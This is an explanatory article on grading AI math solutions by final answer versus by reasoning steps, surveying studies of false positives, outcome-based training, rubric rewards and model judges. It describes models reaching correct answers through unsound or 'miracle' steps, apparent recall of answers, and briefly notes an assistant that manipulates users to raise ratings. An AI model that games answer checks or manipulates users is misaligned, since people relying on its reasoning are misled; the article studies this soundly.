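# Grading final answers and grading reasoning steps as measures of what AI models can do

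## Two ways to score a solution

Researchers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, to measure what an AI model can do. On most benchmarks in mathematics and science, a problem counts as solved when the model's final answer matches a reference answer. Nobody checks the steps the model wrote to reach that answer, which researchers call its written reasoning or chain of thought. A model can reach a correct answer through wrong or missing steps, so a count of correct answers can overstate how many problems it solved soundly. This matters when people will use the steps themselves, for example when a mathematician builds on a proof or someone follows a model's instructions for a laboratory procedure.

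Take the equation 10 − (x − 4) = 8, and suppose a model writes four lines:

1. Open the bracket: 10 − x − 4 = 8.
2. Move the 4 to the other side: 10 − x = 8 − 4.
3. Simplify: 10 − x = 4.
4. So x = 6.

The answer is right, since 10 − (6 − 4) = 8. But line 1 is wrong, because the minus sign in front of the bracket turns −4 into +4. Line 2 makes a second sign error that cancels the first, since −4 should become +4 when it crosses the equals sign. Had the model combined 10 and −4 on the left instead, the error in line 1 would have led to x = −2. A grader who checks only the answer gives this solution full marks, while one who requires sound steps gives it zero. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) includes this pattern in its error taxonomy, alongside solutions that reach the right number by coincidence.

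### What the two scores measure

Answer accuracy (A) is the share of problems on which the final answer matches the reference answer, regardless of the steps. Verified accuracy (V) is the share of problems with a correct final answer and no disqualifying error in the steps, so V can never exceed A. The gap is A − V, in percentage points. A false positive is a solution with a correct final answer but wrong or incomplete reasoning. The false-positive share is the fraction of correct answers that are false positives, (A − V)/A. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls A automatic accuracy, V manual accuracy, and the false-positive share the false positive rate.

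The gap and the false-positive share are easy to confuse, but they can differ a great deal. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated the false-positive share for ten mathematics models of that period on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The table below shows three of the ten models, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

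| Model | A | False-positive share | Gap (points) | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B, fine-tuned on step-by-step solutions | 7.4% | 40.6% | 3.0 | 4.4% |
| WizardMath 70B | 18.7% | 16.5% | 3.1 | 15.6% |
| WizardMath 7B V1.1 | 31.0% | 16.7% | 5.2 | 25.8% |

The LLaMA-2 model and WizardMath 70B have almost the same gap, but about two in five (40.6%) of the LLaMA-2 model's correct answers came with a wrong step in the reasoning, compared with one in six of WizardMath 70B's. Reading 40.6% as the gap would overstate it by a factor of more than ten. The shares are rough because Xia and colleagues used a trained model as the grader and set its cut-off partly using human checks of two of the ten models.

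All of these numbers depend on which flaws disqualify a solution. Wang and colleagues had their annotators mark skipped essential steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misread concepts, but let them ignore minor errors that did not affect the final answer. The instructions in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* allow mistakes that the model itself corrects.

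The gap between a model's answer score and its reasoning score can depend on which errors count. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 237 written solutions and found 24 with a correct answer and some error in the reasoning. In eight of them, the error was in an exploratory branch, or the model repaired it before concluding. In seven, it concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that did not affect the conclusion. Only two had a substantive failure in the argument for the answer. The gap would be about 10 percentage points if any error disqualified a solution, but less than 1 if only failures of the main argument did.

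Step-level accuracy is the share of steps that are correct, and it can be high even when few solutions are correct throughout. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a 20-step solution has only a 36% chance of containing no errors (0.95 to the power 20).

It is also not always clear whether a step is correct. In the algebra example, line 2 does not follow from line 1, but it is true of the original equation. A grader who compares each line with the one before it marks two of the four lines wrong, while a grader who compares each line with the original equation marks only one wrong. A step can also follow from the one before it but be false, as when a model makes a mistake and then calculates correctly from the wrong number. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids the problem by discarding every step after the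 first incorrect one. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) instead scores steps for relevance and coherence as well as correctness. A step is relevant if it addresses a necessary part of the problem, and coherent if it follows from the steps before it.

### Who grades the steps

A human expert can read a solution line by line. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) calls this the gold standard for proofs and bases its main results on it, but notes that it is expensive and slow. Grading research mathematics takes even more people. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), First Proof, a test of AI systems on unpublished research problems, used thirty referees to review 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each. Referees can judge novelty and exposition, and they can ask for revisions where a program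 could only accept or reject. But their verdicts are subjective, and the organisers must repeat the whole effort for every new system.

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's solution. Its written instructions set the grading standard. One set of instructions in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells the judge to act as an olympiad coordinator and give full marks only to a complete proof in which every step is correct and justified. Another tells the judge to read from the beginning, stop at the first error and quote it. Model judges are cheap enough to use on thousands of solutions, but they also make errors.

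A formal checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom use one to test models on 68 open conjectures from a collection of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. The model receives each conjecture as a Lean statement and must prove either the statement or its negation. A program called Comparator then compiles the submission in a sandbox. It accepts the proof only if it establishes exactly the required statement, assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and passes a complete replay through Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each inference.

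Under this arrangement, a model gets no credit for a lucky guess at "true" or "false". A false positive would require a bug in the kernel, Comparator or the sandbox. The Lean statement could still misrepresent the original conjecture, so Bloom reviewed each statement that the team's software had translated. The larger problem is that a formal checker can understate a model's ability. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, often because the argument relies on published results that are missing from Lean's mathematical library. The checker also gives no credit for a proof that the conjecture implies a famous open problem, such as the Collatz conjecture, although mathematicians would often regard such a proof as a definitive answer.

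### Why answers became the default

Matching answers avoids nearly all of this expense and leaves little to dispute. Wang and colleagues criticise the practice but grant that it is efficient, inexpensive and fully automatic. For one of their benchmarks, Luong and colleagues chose olympiad problems with short answers, and reworked some problems to have one, so that a grader could settle correctness quickly. Their automatic grader is a language model that only has to extract the final answer and recognise equivalent forms, such as "all real numbers except −4" and the same set in interval notation. It agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 solutions. No grader of whole proofs comes close to that rate, and Luong and colleagues do not treat their own automatic proof grader as a substitute for experts.

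*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that answer accuracy is widely comparable. Outcome training, a form of reinforcement learning, uses the same easy check to reward a model for a correct final result, ignoring the steps. Answer matching can also underrate a model, since the survey notes that a solution with sound steps may be marked wrong over a rounding difference.

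### From marks on steps to a score

Once a grader has marked the steps, a rule must combine the marks into a score for the solution. The strictest common rule is that all steps must pass, and V as defined above applies it to every error that counts as disqualifying. ReasonEval, the method of Xia and colleagues, is a graded version. For each step, a trained model estimates three probabilities: that the step is correct and useful, that it is correct but makes no progress, and that it is wrong. The step's validity is the sum of the first two probabilities, and its redundancy is the second. A solution's validity is that of its worst step, so good steps elsewhere cannot raise it. Xia and colleagues also tried averaging over the steps, and found that the worst-step rule was better at detecting invalid solutions. Redundancy has no effect on V, since a solution can contain useless steps and still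 be sound.

A less strict method gives partial credit. For olympiad proofs, Luong and colleagues suggest 7 points for a complete and rigorous solution, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly incorrect solution with some relevant results, and 0 otherwise, though their experts could give any whole number from 0 to 7. The average of these points can differ widely from verified accuracy. A model that earned 6 on every problem would score 86%, but its V would be zero under a rule that every step must be right.

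Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, give partial credit but penalise early errors most heavily, on the grounds that an early mistake tends to spoil what comes after it. Their benchmark, ReasoningMath-Plus, has 150 problems, each with a short human-written list of the assertions that a correct solution needs. A model judge marks every step 1 or 0 against that list. The score, called HCRS, is then:

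HCRS = 10 × (correct steps ÷ all steps) − length penalty − first-error penalty, and never less than 0.

The first-error penalty is 5 points when step 1 is wrong, shrinks as the first error comes later, and is zero after step 25. Zheng and colleagues derived this schedule from the solutions, in which first errors were most common at steps 3 to 5. The length penalty depends on r, the difference between the number of steps in the solution and the length of the reference list, divided by the length of the list. The penalty is 4r × eʳ, or 1.5 times that if the solution is shorter than the list, capped at 3 points.

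Suppose the reference list for the algebra example has four entries, so there is no length penalty. With lines 1 and 2 both wrong, the solution starts at 5 points, loses 5 for the error in line 1 and ends at 0. If the judge accepts line 2 because its equation is true, the score is 7.5 − 5 = 2.5. If the list had five entries, a flawless four-line solution would lose about 1.5 points for being too short. HCRS therefore measures conformity to a reference as well as soundness, so the difference between it and answer accuracy is not the gap A minus V.

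Zheng and colleagues ran 14 models on the 150 problems. Of the 2,100 solutions, 996 had the correct answer, so A is 47%. Of those 996, 66 (6.6%) had an HCRS of 3 or less, and Zheng and colleagues regard them as lucky guesses. If those were the only false positives, the gap would be about 3 percentage points. Given the same judge's marks, the gap under an all-steps rule cannot be smaller, because a solution with no wrong step always keeps at least 7 points. It may well be larger, since a solution with a single late error can score far above 3.

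The paper's headline comparison makes the gap look larger than this because it compares the highest answer score, 5.8 out of 10, with the average blended score, 4.36. The blended score is 70% HCRS and 30% answer correctness. The average answer score was 4.7, and the highest blended score was 5.14.

Partial credit can also be higher than answer accuracy. A mostly right solution with a mistake in its last line gets no marks for the answer but most of the marks for the steps. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) instructs its judge to record separate verdicts on the reasoning and the answer, so broadly valid reasoning with a copying mistake at the end can count as correct reasoning with an incorrect answer. Zheng and colleagues saw the same effect across their models when they trained another grader that averages its marks over the steps and applies no penalties. It gave the models between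 6.58 and 8.50 out of 10, all above the best answer score of 5.8.

### A simple model of the gap

Two quantities are enough to show how A and V move together. Let s be the chance that a model produces a sound solution to a problem, and let g be the chance that an unsound solution still lands on the right answer. Assume for now that sound steps always give the right answer. Then every sound solution counts towards both scores, and a fraction g of the unsound ones counts towards A alone:

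V = s

A = s + (1 − s)g

The gap is (1 − s)g, and the false-positive share is (1 − s)g divided by A. With g = 0.25, which is what blind guessing among four options would give, the results are:

| s (equal to V) | A | Gap (points) | False-positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 12.5 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 2.5 | 2.7% |

The chance that an unsound solution reaches the correct answer is the same in every row. Half of the weak model's correct answers come from unsound solutions, but hardly any of the strong model's do, because the strong model produces few unsound solutions. A false-positive share measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to the share for a much better or much worse one. The formula also implies that answer scores understate improvement. From the top row to the bottom, V rises by 70 points but A rises by only 52.5.

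In practice, g varies. Do and colleagues looked at solutions to school word problems that contained at least one invalid step. The share of these with a correct answer is a direct estimate of g. It was 52% when every step was relevant and coherent, and 24% when some step was not. Both figures are uncertain because the sample held only about fifty unsound solutions. The difference makes sense, since a solution with a local error in a good approach is more likely to reach the correct answer than one whose reasoning has become irrelevant or incoherent.

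Sound steps can also lead to a wrong answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) allows for this in its analysis of outcome training. In the present notation, its formula is A = sα + (1 − s)g, where α is the chance that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer. The simple model sets α to 1. With s = 0.9, α = 0.95 and g = 0.25, A is 0.88, so correct reasoning is more common than correct answers. V is sα, or 0.855, because it counts only sound solutions that also reach the right answer.

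Repeated attempts make lucky answers count for more. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts gives the correct answer. If a model never solves a problem soundly (s = 0) and g is still 0.25, the chance of at least one correct answer in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, while the chance of a sound solution remains zero. Wen and colleagues propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which credits an attempt only when both the reasoning and the answer are correct.

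## Short-answer mathematics and how wrong steps reach right answers

Researchers have checked the reasoning behind models' correct answers by hand since at least 2022, when Google researchers built Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) scored Minerva on final answers alone, then checked how many of the correct ones had sound reasoning. The team read the 62-billion-parameter version's solutions to 100 MATH questions, 20 at each of the five difficulty levels. The share of false positives, meaning correct answers with unsound reasoning, was under 5% at levels 1 and 3, 10% at level 2, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5. The average was 8%, weighted by how often the model was right at each level.

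That model answered 27.6% of MATH questions correctly, so 8% of those answers is a gap of only about 2 percentage points. The 30% rate for the hardest level is uncertain. All five rates appear to be counts out of 20 correct answers, so 30% would be six solutions, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 50%. The rates still rise with difficulty, as the simple model of the gap predicts, because few solutions to hard problems are sound.

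### Why repeated sampling makes it worse

Researchers often let a model attempt the same problem many times. When Lewkowycz and colleagues took 256 solutions per problem and scored the most common answer, Minerva got 43.4% of MATH right. Its pass@256, the share of problems where at least one of the 256 solutions reached the right answer, was 84.5%. A wrong derivation that happens to reach the right answer is enough for pass@k, but it rarely decides the vote because wrong derivations scatter over many different answers.

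Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected problems on which the vote failed and a single attempt had the right answer. They estimated that about 30% of those answers were false positives, and that pass@256 without false positives would be above 68%. Removing false positives could therefore lower pass@256 by as much as 16 points, compared with 2 points for single-answer accuracy.

More attempts produce more false positives because they let a model reach right answers on problems it rarely solves soundly. Suppose the model solves a problem soundly once in 1,000 attempts, and its unsound solutions reach the right answer 1% of the time. With one attempt, the model nearly always fails, so the problem hardly affects its score. With 256 attempts, it has a 94% chance of at least one correct answer and a 23% chance of at least one sound solution.

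Wang and colleagues tested whether better ways of using many attempts would help. They ran general-purpose Llama models and specialised Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH, the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and olympiad problems from Omni-MATH. In some runs, a trained scorer picked the best of N complete solutions or weighted a vote among them. In others, a scorer guided a search that built the solution step by step. Both A and V generally rose with N, but the gap between them persisted under every method.

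The false-positive share also rose with the difficulty of the benchmark. The increase was marked for the largest Qwen model when a scorer chose among 256 solutions. Model size did not reliably predict the share. On AIME, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a higher share than a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model because the Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

These results also lower the estimate of how much a better scorer could improve the selection of solutions. On AIME, pass@N was far above the score for the solution that the scorer picked, but the difference was much smaller once annotators had removed the false positives. Wang and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering, so their false-positive rates may not apply to current systems.

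### Routes from a wrong step to the right answer

In some of Wang and colleagues' examples, models gave correct short answers despite wrong or missing work. One problem needed the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The model computed 3.318 instead of 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way. Another problem was to find the last digit of a tower of powers made of 24 copies of the number 24. The model misread the definition and used four copies, but the last digit is 6 in both cases. In a third example, a Llama model wrote seven steps with headings describing what it would calculate, calculated nothing, and then gave the correct answer, 245.

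*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* sorts such cases into six types. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by rewarding only its final answers, then collected four of its solutions to each of 170 competition questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the categories, and four annotators then checked the solutions and revised the list. One solution can have several types of flaw.

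| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims the rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Jumps from confused or invalid steps to the correct result | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
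| Irrelevant errors | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. Neglected preconditions and irrelevant errors make up 49 of the 131 entries, and a lenient grader would forgive many of them. Miracle Steps are harder to excuse. In an example from the grading instructions, a model solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and writes the correct value, x = 73, on the next line.

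To find out where such values come from, the researchers made the model answer without steps and kept its 64 most probable answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. This share was 83% for problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for other false positives. So the model can often reach the correct answer without a derivation, and a failing derivation can end with a jump to that answer.

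The researchers think that memorisation from training data is a significant contributor. They argue that the problems are too hard for easy shortcuts and the possible answers too varied for guessing. But 64 candidates leave room for many guesses, and some of them look like educated ones, which weakens the argument. One AIME question concerns a game with up to 2,024 tokens. The model's candidates included 506, 1,012 and 1,518, which are a quarter, a half and three quarters of 2,024, and the correct answer, 809, is about two fifths of it. The researchers call the link to memorisation correlational.

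A solution printed by Wen and colleagues looks more like recall. The problem, from the 2024 AIME, is to find the probability that a random red and blue colouring of an octagon's corners can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. Qwen2.5-32B, which had no outcome training, counted the suitable colourings with zero to four blue corners as 1, 8, 20, 40 and 46. The true counts are 1, 8, 28, 56 and 22. Both lists add up to 115, so the final answer was correct. Three errors are unlikely to cancel exactly by chance, and the question was public before the model was released.

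Correct answers can generally be explained without memorisation. Lewkowycz and colleagues took 20 problems that Minerva had answered correctly by majority vote and changed the wording or the numbers. Minerva was not clearly more accurate on the originals than on the changed versions. But problems that the majority vote gets right are the least likely to have been solved by luck.

Stronger models also produce false positives. The researchers behind the Miracle Steps study picked 32 questions on which their small model had reached the right answer at least once in 32 attempts, but never soundly. They gave these to four leading models of 2025 and had people check the solutions. The counts of correct and flawed solutions give these scores:

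| Model | A | V | Gap (points) | False-positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 91% | 78% | 12.5 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 59% | 25 | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 81% | 47% | 34 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 78% | 41% | 37.5 | 48% |

The four answer scores span 13 points and the verified scores span 37. These gaps are much larger than one would expect on an ordinary benchmark, because the researchers chose questions that invite unsound solutions. The result for o4-mini partly reflects how little it writes, since annotators could not always tell whether it had skipped a step in its reasoning or only in its write-up.

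### What outcome training does to the steps

A reward for the final answer is the same whether the solution is lucky or sound, so outcome training might teach a model to reach right answers through wrong steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran an early controlled comparison of the two kinds of feedback at DeepMind. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and started every run from the same 70-billion-parameter model.

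In the purest answer-based run, the researchers showed the model five worked examples, sampled 96 solutions per problem, trained the model on those with the correct answer, and repeated the cycle. In the purest step-based run, they trained the model to imitate human-written solutions. Other runs added a scorer, a second model that rates solutions. An answer-trained scorer learns to predict after each step whether the final answer will be right, while a step-trained scorer learns from human marks on the steps.

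For each main variant, human raters then looked for major mistakes in 200 solutions with correct answers. Uesato and colleagues call the false-positive share "trace error". The last two columns below are calculated from the others.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | A | False-positive share | Gap (points) | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Majority vote | 76.5% | 19.8% | 15.1 | 61.4% |
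| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 77.7% | 11.4% | 8.9 | 68.8% |
| Human-written steps, then answers only | Majority vote | 79.8% | 12.1% | 9.7 | 70.1% |
| Answers only | Answer-trained scorer | 83.4% | 12.4% | 10.3 | 73.1% |
| Human-written steps | Answer-trained scorer | 85.2% | 4.4% | 3.7 | 81.5% |
| Rewards from answer-trained scorer | Answer-trained scorer | 86.2% | 5.5% | 4.7 | 81.5% |
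| Human-written steps, then rewards from answer-trained scorer | Answer-trained scorer | 87.3% | 3.4% | 3.0 | 84.3% |
| Human-written steps, then rewards from step-trained scorer | Step-trained scorer | 87.1% | 3.8% | 3.3 | 83.8% |

The first two rows differ by about 1 point in A and by more than 7 in V, so the two methods would have looked equivalent on a benchmark that grades only final answers. But the V estimates are noisy. The first row's 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both raters must object to a solution and rises to 31.7% if one objection is enough. The second row's range, 4.8% to 18.0%, overlaps with the first's.

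One solution from the answers-only model reaches the right answer despite a nonsensical step. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got 12. Training does not penalize such errors because the reward depends only on the final answer.

The answer-trained scorer's ratings agreed with human marks on the steps 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer to check it. If so, rewards from this scorer are rough feedback on the steps, which would explain why they produced far fewer false positives than rewards for the answer itself. The best model on both measures combined the two kinds of feedback, learning first from human-written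 steps and then from the answer-trained scorer.

Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics may be a favourable case for grading final answers, because wrong steps usually lead to a wrong answer. In other settings, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get better satisfaction ratings.

### Rewarding the steps with rubrics

The Miracle Steps study repeated the comparison with newer methods and harder problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. The rubrics require, for example, an explicit check of conditions and a stated link between steps, and they must accept any valid method. Gemini then marked sample solutions against the rubrics, and the researchers trained a small model to predict the marks. They also trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on about 9,000 problems. One copy received a reward of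 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, while the other received the rubric mark as its reward.

They tested both on the 30 AIME questions of 2024, with up to 1,024 attempts at each and Gemini checking the reasoning:

| Reward in training | Standard pass@1024 | Verified pass@1024 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 57.9% | 26.7% | 31.2 |
| Rubric mark | 83.9% | 62.6% | 21.3 |

The standard scores mean little with 1,024 attempts per question, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would score about 64%, more than the answer-trained model did. That model's verified score levelled off at around 64 attempts. The rubric-trained model's verified score was more than twice as high, which is strong evidence that rewarding the steps helps, although the test had only 30 questions.

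The evidence that rubrics reduce false positives is weaker. The study reports that Miracle Steps fell 71%, from 175 to 50. But that count leaves out flawed solutions that Gemini gave full marks on the rubric, and a rubric reward cannot correct those flaws. Human labels on a separate sample show a smaller change. Reasoning was flawed in 152 of the answer-trained model's 403 correct answers (38%) and in 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 (33%). Most of the improvement came from additional sound solutions rather than fewer flawed ones.

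### A larger gap on olympiad problems

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined two much stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both produced by outcome training. Their dataset, MathOlympiadEval, includes 146 problems with a checkable final answer. Graduate students with experience in mathematical competitions reviewed the reasoning in three rounds and passed a solution only if every step followed from the problem and earlier steps.

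| Source of problems | Problems | A | V | Gap (points) | False-positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 88.1% | 47.5% | 40.6 | 46% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 41.9% | 0% | 41.9 | 100% |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 92.9% | 53.6% | 39.3 | 42% |
| All | 146 | 80.1% | 39.7% | 40.4 | 50% |

The gap is about 40 points in every row, but the false-positive share ranges from 42% to 100%. On the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, none of the 13 correct answers was backed by sound reasoning. Those problems normally require a full proof, but a model can often find the answer by trying small cases. Across the dataset, logical fallacies accounted for 59.8% of the flawed solutions and guessing for 34.1%. Faulty handling of inequalities was a separate category.

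Developers use the OpenMathReasoning collection to train other models, so flawed solutions in it could spread. The paper's text gives 57.7% as the share of flawed solutions, but in its results table 57.7% is the share of correct answers with sound reasoning, which leaves about 42% flawed.

Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to outcome training. Their data cannot establish that, because they did not grade the same models before the training, when the share of false positives might have been even higher.

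### The case that answer rewards improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues did make a before-and-after comparison, and it favours outcome training. They were responding to a puzzle that Yang Yue and colleagues documented in 2025. A model given outcome training scores higher on a single attempt than the untrained model, but when each gets many attempts, the untrained model catches up and often overtakes it. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training adds no new reasoning ability and only makes the model more likely to find solutions it could already reach.

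Wen and colleagues suspected that lucky answers were inflating the untrained model's score. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after outcome training, on five benchmarks with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. A smaller DeepSeek model checked each solution three times. On ordinary pass@K, the untrained model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, which also requires sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because the exam took place after the model's training data cut-off.

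The other benchmarks gave less support. On MATH-500 and AMC23, two easier sets, the untrained model soon found sound solutions too, so the two models differed little. On a set with many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attributed this to training data that contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

The judge may also be unreliable. With 1,024 attempts, a problem counts as solved if the judge wrongly accepts even one flawed solution. The trained model scored well even when all three checks had to pass, but three checks by the same judge are likely to miss the same errors.

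Wen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Their training method samples a group of solutions to the same problem and gives each a reward of 1 or 0 for its answer. It then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, σ. Solutions with a positive result become more likely, and those with a negative result become less likely. In the notation of the simple model (s for the chance of sound reasoning, α and g for the chances that sound and unsound reasoning give the right answer), the average results in a large group are:

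Sound solutions: (1 − s)(α − g) ÷ σ

Unsound solutions: −s(α − g) ÷ σ

Whenever α is greater than g, the first is positive and the second negative, so training favours sound reasoning although nobody checks the steps.

They then repeated the training themselves and tracked the reasoning steps throughout. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the start and kept rising, so the share of false positives fell. CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved within the first 20 training steps.

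### How both findings can hold

The studies make different comparisons. Wen and colleagues compare an outcome-trained model with the same model before that training. Uesato and colleagues and the Miracle Steps study compare answer-based training with training on the steps. Guo and colleagues check whether the reasoning is flawless. Outcome training can improve a model's reasoning, but by less than feedback on the steps would, and still leave half of the correct answers supported by unsound reasoning.

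The averages in Wen and colleagues' argument also don't show how individual unsound solutions are rewarded when they reach the right answer. Suppose s = 0.2, α = 0.95 and g = 0.25. The group's average reward is then 0.39 and σ is 0.49, so every solution with a correct answer gets +1.25 and every other solution gets −0.80. Unsound solutions average −0.29 because three quarters of them reach wrong answers. The other quarter get +1.25, the same as sound solutions with correct answers.

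V and the gap can therefore grow together. In the weakest case in the simple model, A was 40% and V was 20%. If training taught the AI to produce only the solutions that had reached correct answers, in the same proportions as before, A would rise to 100% and V to 50%, and the gap would grow from 20 points to 50. The second and third rows of Uesato and colleagues' results show a much smaller change of this kind. Adding answer-based training raised V from 68.8% to 70.1% and the gap from 8.9 to 9.7 points, although the change in the false-positive share was too small to be statistically significant.

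The false-positive share falls only if sound methods carry over to new problems better than lucky ones do. They usually should, since an error that cancels out in one problem will rarely cancel out in the next. But some shortcuts work repeatedly, such as recalling an answer or assuming that the extreme case is the symmetric one. For those, g is close to α, so the pressure towards sound reasoning, which is proportional to α − g, almost disappears. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can then reinforce wrong reasoning.

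After 180 steps of their own training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly on nearly every attempt, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning. When every attempt at a question gets the same reward, the rewards no longer distinguish sound solutions from flawed ones, so further training on that question cannot remove the remaining flaws.

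## Olympiad inequalities graded by answer and by step

One of the largest reported gaps comes from IneqMath, a benchmark of olympiad-level inequalities. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested 29 models on it in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*. Grok 3 mini, a reasoning model from xAI, gave the right answer to 71.5% of the problems, but only 6.0% of its solutions had both a right answer and steps that passed inspection. This 65.5-point gap is well above the 40 points that Guo and colleagues found with human graders.

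### Turning a proof into a short answer

An inequality problem normally states the inequality and asks for a proof, so there is no answer to match. Sheng and colleagues rewrote proof problems in two ways. Take the task of proving that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for all positive a and b:

- **Bound problem:** find the largest constant C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) always holds. The answer is 2.
- **Relation problem:** choose the symbol that belongs between a + b and 2√(ab). The options are ≤, ≥, =, <, > and "none of the above", and the answer is ≥.

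In *CHAMP* (2024), Mao, Kim and Zhou had already turned inequality proofs into questions about the largest or smallest value of an expression.

Sheng and colleagues argue that the rewritten problems keep the core reasoning of the originals. This is true for a model that proves its answer, but a model can now answer without a proof. A full solution to the bound problem must show that no constant above 2 works, which follows from setting a = b = 1, where the inequality becomes 2 ≥ C. It must also show that 2 works for every a and b, which follows from expanding (√a − √b)² ≥ 0. The original problem required only this second part, which a model can now skip and still get the answer right.

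The test set has 96 bound problems and 104 relation problems. Medal-level olympiad competitors wrote them for the benchmark, and a separate group of experts had to agree unanimously that each problem was solvable and its reference answer was correct. The team moved the easier problems to a development set and kept the test answers private. Models may have seen similar problems in training, but they are less likely to be recalling particular answers here than on the public competition questions in the previous section.

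### Five judges for each solution

Five model judges read each solution. One compares the final answer with the reference and requires an exact value, so it accepts √2/2 for 1/√2 but rejects 6.28318530718 for 2π. The other four each check for one kind of flaw.

| Judge | What makes a solution fail |
|---|---|
| Toy case | It draws a general conclusion from particular values, such as a = b = c = 1, or from letting a variable approach zero or infinity |
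| Logical gap | It makes an important claim without support, such as an unspecified "numerical check" |
| Approximation | It does arithmetic with rounded values, such as 1.414 for √2 |
| Calculation | It gets a numerical calculation wrong, which the judge tests by running the calculation as Python code |

Solutions may still use examples to explore a problem, show that a bound is attained or disprove a claim. A solution counts towards V only if it passes all five judges.

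The models were instructed to solve each problem with clear, rigorous and logically sound steps. The table shows six of the results, and its last three columns are calculated from A and V. The final column is g, the chance in the simple model of the gap that an unsound solution still reaches the right answer.

| Model | A | V | Gap (points) | False-positive share | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 65.5 | 92% | 0.70 |
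| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 49.5 | 76% | 0.59 |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 54.5 | 87% | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 9.5% | 53.0 | 85% | 0.59 |
| Grok 3 | 54.5% | 3.5% | 51.0 | 94% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% | 34.5 | 92% | 0.36 |

Larger models gave more correct answers, but V hardly rose with size. Logical gaps were the most common fault. On average across models, the logical-gap judge failed 85.0% of solutions, the toy-case judge 59.7%, the approximation judge 26.9% and the calculation judge 6.8%. These rates include solutions with wrong answers, and one solution can fail several judges.

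### Finding a bound without proving it

Of Grok 3 mini's 200 solutions, 12 passed every judge. Of the other 188, 131 had the right answer, which gives g = 0.70. Random guessing would score 8.5% on this test, and always giving the most frequent answer would score 18.0%. So most of these answers came from a method that usually finds the right answer without proving it, rather than from blind guessing.

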